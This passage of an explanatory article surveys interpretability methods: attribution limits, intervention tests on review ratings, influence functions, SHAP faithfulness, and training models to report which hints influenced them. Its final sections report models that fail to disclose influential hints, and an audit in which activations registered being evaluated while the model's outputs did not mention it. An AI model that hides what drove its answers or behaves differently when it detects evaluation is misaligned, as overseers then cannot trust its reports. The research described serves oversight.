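| Possible rule | "3/10" | "7 people in 10 walked out" |
|---|---|---|
| "10" counts as positive | Positive | Positive |
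| "7" and "10" together count as positive | No effect | Positive |
| A score above 5 out of 10 counts as positive, and a lower one as negative | Negative | No effect |

Some developers might accept the third rule, while the first two are plainly faults. The highlights are the same for all three.

Colin and colleagues describe a similar limit for images, where an attribution shows which region matters but not which feature of it the model uses. A highlight on a fox's ear, for example, does not show whether the model responds to the ear's shape, size or colour. They tested this with a network that often confused kit foxes with red foxes, and none of the six attribution methods helped people predict its answers. Across their experiments, methods were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked alike. A standard deletion score did not predict which methods would help people,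 and if anything the relationship was negative. The fox experiment used only one pair of classes, so it remains a hypothesis that the methods failed because they show only where to look.

### Why the studies disagree

Training in machine learning does not seem to be the main difference between the successes and the failures. Crowd workers did well with the wolves and the newsgroup posts, while the computer science and statistics students gained little from explanations of film reviews. People with a technical background may also lack practice with these tools. In *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text* (2024), 27 of the 36 participating computer science students and researchers had never worked with explanation methods.

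The tasks differed more. The wolf classifier followed one simple rule about something large and easy to name, and in the original study its mistakes revealed the rule. The newsgroup participants compared two classifiers side by side, which is easier than deciding whether a single one is good enough. Hase and Bansal's students had to predict the outputs of a network that combined many words, and they could not look back at the examples, as Colin and colleagues' participants could.

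Whether readers can find a shortcut also depends on whether they know what good evidence would look like. Anyone with a basic knowledge of religion can see that "Posting" has nothing to do with atheism. But most people cannot tell whether "family" is a reasonable sign of a fake hotel review, so they have no reason to object when an explanation highlights it.

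## Confirming what a model relies on by intervention

If an explanation highlights "7" and "10" in a positive review, a developer can hypothesize that the classifier's prediction depends on the rating. She can test this without another explanation method by changing the rating and running the classifier again.

### Changing only the rating

Suppose the developer collects 200 reviews that the classifier labels positive and that contain both "7/10" and some other number, as in "7 years later". She makes three edits to each review, one at a time, and gets these results:

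| Edit | Verdicts that become negative |
|---|---|
| "7/10" to "3/10" | 72 of 200 (36%) |
| "7/10" to "8/10" | 2 of 200 (1%) |
| The other number to "3" | 4 of 200 (2%) |

The last two edits are controls. If the classifier were sensitive to any small change to a number, they would reverse about as many of its predictions as the first edit. All three edits are applied to the same reviews, so differences between reviews can't explain the difference in how many predictions they reverse.

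The results also help to identify the rule. They fit a rule that treats 3 as a bad score and 8 as a good one. A classifier that counts "10" as positive would not respond to any of these edits, and one that responds to "7" and "10" together would lose that evidence with "8/10" as well as with "3/10".

The verdicts on the 128 reviews that stayed positive may also depend on the rating. A logit can fall a long way without changing the verdict, so the developer should record the logits too. Even a result of zero reversals would not rule out dependence on the rating, because an edit that reverses 3% of verdicts in general has about a 5% chance of reversing none in a sample of 100.

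This experiment shows that the model relies on the rating, in the sense that its output depends on the rating in these reviews. It does not show how the model processes the rating, because networks that process it differently could produce the same table.

Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, edited real ratings in this way. They trained BERT on 5,000 IMDB reviews and tested it on 100 reviews that contained a rating. Removing the rating reversed 9% of the predictions. Subtracting it from 10, so that 1 became 9, reversed 34%, and replacing it with the worst rating in positive reviews and the best in negative ones reversed 38%. Removal probably had a smaller effect because the rest of the review usually supports the same verdict as the rating. A developer who only removed the rating would therefore have underestimated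 how much the classifier relied on it.

They reported control edits for a classifier of abusive tweets but not for the film reviews. Masking a random token changed 1.8% of the classifier's predictions, while masking "white" changed 33.3% and masking "the" changed 12.7%. The figure for "the" is surprisingly high, but predictions for tweets that contain "the" may just be easier to reverse, which is why control edits should use the same texts as the edits they are compared with.

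Some edits should change a model's answer. Pezeshkpour and colleagues tested a model that answers yes/no questions about a passage by changing "Is X the same as Y?" to "Is X different from Y?". Every answer should have reversed, but only 23% did. The model often fails to respond to the meaning of the question, although this test does not show what it uses instead.

### Repeated queries

Bilodeau and colleagues proved that SHAP and Integrated Gradients can be no better than guessing at determining whether a model relies on a feature. They recommend querying the model directly instead. The developer sets the feature to many random values within a range and concludes that the model relies on it if the output changes. This test never flags a feature that has no effect, but it can miss one that does if none of the random values changes the output.

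To calculate how often that happens, they assume that the output cannot change faster than some rate $L$. A change of size $\varepsilon$ must then show up over a whole stretch of values, and the probability of detecting it with $n$ queries is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

where $\delta$ is the size of the range. With $L = 1$, a range of 0.05 and a change of 0.01, each query succeeds with probability 0.4, so five queries detect the change 92% of the time. The number grows very quickly with more features. If a query has to land in the right stretch for ten features at once, it succeeds with probability $0.4^{10}$, or about 0.0001. That is consistent with the estimate by Bilodeau and colleagues that ten features need roughly 20,000 queries for a detection rate above 90%.

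A rating from 1 to 10 has only ten values, so the developer can try them all on each review without assuming anything about $L$, which is usually unknown for a real network.

To test a cue by intervention, a developer must already know what to vary. A 200-word review contains 19,900 pairs of words, and with a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens there are about six million ways to replace a single word. Attribution can shorten the search by suggesting candidates, but a developer who relies on it alone will not test any cue it misses.

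### Searching the training data for unknown cues

Another source of candidates is the training data, where the model learned the shortcut. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted a technique from statistics to estimate which training examples were most responsible for a prediction. Removing each example and retraining the model would take far too long, so the method approximates the effect from gradients:

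$$I_i = \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{test}}^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_i$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's weights, $\mathcal{L}_i$ is its error on training example $i$, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{test}}$ is its error on the text in question, treating the model's prediction as correct. $H$ describes the curvature of the average training error. The score is positive if, after the correction for curvature, changing the weights to fit the training example also makes the model more confident in its prediction. Removing such an example should make the model less confident.

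Influence functions score each training example by estimating how much it affected a prediction, but the estimates are mathematically guaranteed only for simpler models than BERT. Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, therefore checked the scores by retraining BERT. Removing the 10% of training examples with the highest scores lowered BERT's confidence by 6.0% on average for film reviews and 11.6% for natural language inference. Removing a random 10% lowered it by 1.7% for film reviews and raised it by 0.1% for natural language inference. Scoring 10,000 training examples for one test sentence took about ten minutes on a graphics card.

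The method can suggest cues that word highlights cannot show. Inference models tend to predict that a hypothesis follows from the premise if the two share most of their words. In the pair "The manager was encouraged by the secretary" and "The secretary encouraged the manager", the cue is this overlap, and highlighting every shared word would mark nearly the whole text. But the most influential training examples for this pair also had a lot of overlap. In one of them, the premise and the hypothesis were both "Because you're having fun."

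Han and colleagues measured this by fitting a curve to the overlap of training examples at each level of influence. A large positive coefficient means that overlap is highest among the examples with the strongest influence in either direction. The average coefficient was 0.0033 for test pairs with complete overlap and 0.00065 for ordinary pairs. However, the average was almost the same whether the model had answered that the hypothesis followed or that it didn't, so the measure can't show that overlap decided the answer. Han and colleagues acknowledge that finding a cue in influential examples isn't enough evidence that the model used it. A developer could get better evidence by replacing the shared words with synonyms and seeing whether the answer changes.

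Reading whole training examples to find what they have in common is slow. Pezeshkpour and colleagues therefore score the tokens inside them. For each test review, their method, training-feature attribution, takes the training reviews with the highest and lowest influence, picks the top-scoring token from each, and lists the tokens that come up most often. They tried several versions and recorded how often a number from 1 to 10 was among the top five tokens for a review with a rating:

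| Method | Reviews with a number in the top five |
|---|---|
| Random tokens | 1.7% |
| Influential examples alone | 0% |
| Gradient alone | 64% |
| Integrated Gradients alone | 78% |
| Six combined versions | 48% to 99% |

The best combinations did very well, but two of the six did worse than Integrated Gradients alone. The test also favours every method that explains individual reviews, because all 100 reviews contained a rating, and a developer who does not know about ratings would have no reason to assemble such a set. Inverting the rating reversed only 34% of the verdicts, so a method that lists a number for 99% of the reviews may sometimes exaggerate the rating's importance.

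In a small study, nine graduate students looked for planted cues, such as a neutral adjective that appeared mainly in positive reviews. They saw ten misclassified reviews with each type of explanation and could also type their own texts into the model. They identified 3.7% of the cues with influential examples alone, 31.6% with Integrated Gradients, and 47.0% with a combined method. They also queried the model most often with the combined method, an average of 28.6 times compared with 6.4 for influential examples alone. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the extra queries, perhaps because the explanations gave the students ideas to test.

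### The dispute over averaged gradients

Pezeshkpour and colleagues reduced each token's gradient vector to the average of its entries. They preferred this to the L2 norm because an average keeps its sign, and they cited earlier work that had found averaging effective. According to Bastings and colleagues, the averaging is why the group's search for a planted token succeeded only 12% to 13% of the time.

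The current version of Pezeshkpour and colleagues' paper does not contain that figure, and reports that averaged gradients found a rating in 64% of the reviews. The two numbers are hard to compare because one counts only cases where the planted token ranks first in a short sentence, while the other counts any full review with a number in the top five. Neither group compared the average with the norm on real ratings, so it is unclear how often the norm would have found a rating in the other 36% of reviews.

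### Changing internal activations

Researchers can learn which internal steps matter by intervening on activations, the numbers a network computes between input and output. They can set an activation to zero, add to it, or replace it with its value from another run. For example, they might run a classifier on the "7/10" and "3/10" versions of a review and copy the output of one attention head from the second run into the first. If the prediction becomes negative, the classifier uses information about the rating from that head's output. This result calls for some caution because the copied value may combine with other activations in a way that never occurs in normal use.

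Researchers can also use such interventions to check attribution scores for internal features. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) did this for GPT-2 Small in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation vector as a combination of many features, most of them zero for any given text. They trained a linear classifier, or probe, to predict the sentiment of film-review sentences from these features, and used SHAP to score each feature's contribution to the probe's prediction. They then increased 116 features one at a time and measured how much the difference between GPT-2's logits for "wonderful" and "awful" changed.

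The rank correlation between the size of a feature's SHAP score and the size of its measured effect was 0.256. For direction (whether the feature pushed towards "wonderful" or "awful"), the correlation was −0.054, which was not statistically significant. With a small neural network as the probe, the correlations were 0.279 for size and −0.157 for direction, and the correlation for direction was again not statistically significant.

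The result for direction is probably due to how the researchers averaged the scores. For a linear probe, the average SHAP score of feature $j$ over many sentences is

$$\Phi_j = w_j\,(\bar{x}_j - \mu_j)$$

where $w_j$ is the probe's weight, $\bar{x}_j$ is the feature's average in the sentences under study and $\mu_j$ is its average in the background sentences. Both sets came from the same collection, so the difference between the averages is mostly chance. If a feature has a weight of 2 and averages of 0.48 and 0.50, its score is −0.04, although it counts as evidence for a positive review. The plain weights, which don't have this problem, had a correlation of 0.410 with the measured direction. SHAP scores for individual sentences also did better on direction than the averages did.

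SHAP explained the probe, while the interventions measured effects on GPT-2. The probe may use a feature that predicts sentiment but has little effect on GPT-2's next word. The low correlations are therefore good evidence that such scores are a poor guide to what GPT-2 does, but weaker evidence that SHAP misdescribes the model it is applied to. Xie and Al-Moubayed also found that SHAP, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input agreed with one another much more closely than with the measured effects, so agreement between methods cannot replace an intervention.

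### Models built to be explained

Other researchers change how the model is trained. In August 2026, Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs presented Steerling-8B, which has a layer of concepts between the transformer and the output. Its developers built a library of more than 33,000 concepts, labelled over a trillion tokens of text with them, and trained the model to predict these labels in addition to learning from masked text. Each logit is an exact sum of contributions from labelled concepts and from parts without labels, so a user can see how much a concept contributed and then suppress it to check that contribution.

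The sum is exact only for the last step. If "7/10" activates a concept labelled "praise", the explanation will attribute the output to praise, and the user must still trace the concept back to the words that activated it.

As the models grew, they predicted concepts more accurately and routed more of each prediction through those concepts. These measurements do not show how often a token highlight misses a shortcut or falsely indicates one. Guide Labs built the model and has a commercial interest in its success, so independent tests with planted shortcuts would be valuable.

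### Models trained to report what they used

A model can also learn to report which information changed its answer. Zhou, Sang and colleagues tested this in *Did the Model Use That?* (October 2026) using questions that came with a hint, such as a user's suggested answer or the output of a search tool. They counted a hint as influential if the model followed it but gave the same answer at most once in four attempts without it. They counted a hint as non-influential if the model did not follow it, or gave the suggested answer in at least three of the four attempts without it.

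Eleven leading models did badly when prompted to name what they had relied on. Nine of them identified an influential suggestion in only 1% to 31% of cases. GPT-5 mini did so in 71% of cases, but it also identified 65% of the suggestions that had made no difference as influential.

Their training method, CREDIT, takes a model's own responses and replaces only the last line, which states what the answer relied on. The new line follows from the test with the hint removed, so nobody has to label the examples by hand. The table shows the error rates for user suggestions before and after training:

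| Model | Influential suggestions omitted | Non-influential suggestions credited |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 100% → 14% | 1% → 14% |
| Qwen3-14B | 19% → 6% | 21% → 14% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 66% → 7% | 14% → 20% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 56% → 19% | 19% → 12% |

These figures make the task look easier than it is, because a model rarely gives a wrong answer that a user suggested unless the suggestion influenced it. The task is harder when the model agrees with the suggestion but might have given the same answer anyway. For Qwen3-8B, the average of the success rates on influential and non-influential suggestions was 0.77 in these cases, compared with 0.86 overall and 0.50 for guessing.

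Training the model to acknowledge the suggestion in its reasoning instead did not help the user, as the score was 0.74 for the reasoning but 0.50 for the final answer. CREDIT also transferred only partly to new kinds of hint. For example, it barely improved reports about notes in the system prompt. When a prompt contained two conflicting hints and the influential one was another AI's answer, the Qwen models named that hint only 8% to 9% of the time.

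Like occlusion, this definition of influence misses redundant cues, so if either of two hints is enough to produce the same answer, neither counts as influential. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that they measure whether the answer changes, not what the model relied on internally. When the stakes are high, they recommend rerunning the model without each piece of information. The reports also name a whole source, such as a retrieved passage, so a developer still has to find out which words in it mattered.

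### Translating internal activity into text

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) train two copies of a language model together. One turns an activation into a text description, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from that text. The training rewards accurate reconstruction. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model's activations represented the situation as an evaluation but its output did not mention this. The researchers checked these findings with other methods.

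In December's *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) argues that it has become more urgent for Anthropic to improve, evaluate and deploy methods that inspect activations directly. Lindsey's reason is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who read only a model's outputs and written reasoning may catch fewer faults.

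Accurate reconstruction does not guarantee faithfulness, because a description may correctly report that an activation contains the rating "7/10" even if the model never uses the rating. The second copy turns text into activations, so a researcher could change "7/10" to "3/10" in the description, put the reconstructed activation back into the model, and see whether the verdict changes. To control for reconstruction errors, the researcher would compare the result with the verdict from an activation reconstructed from the unedited description.
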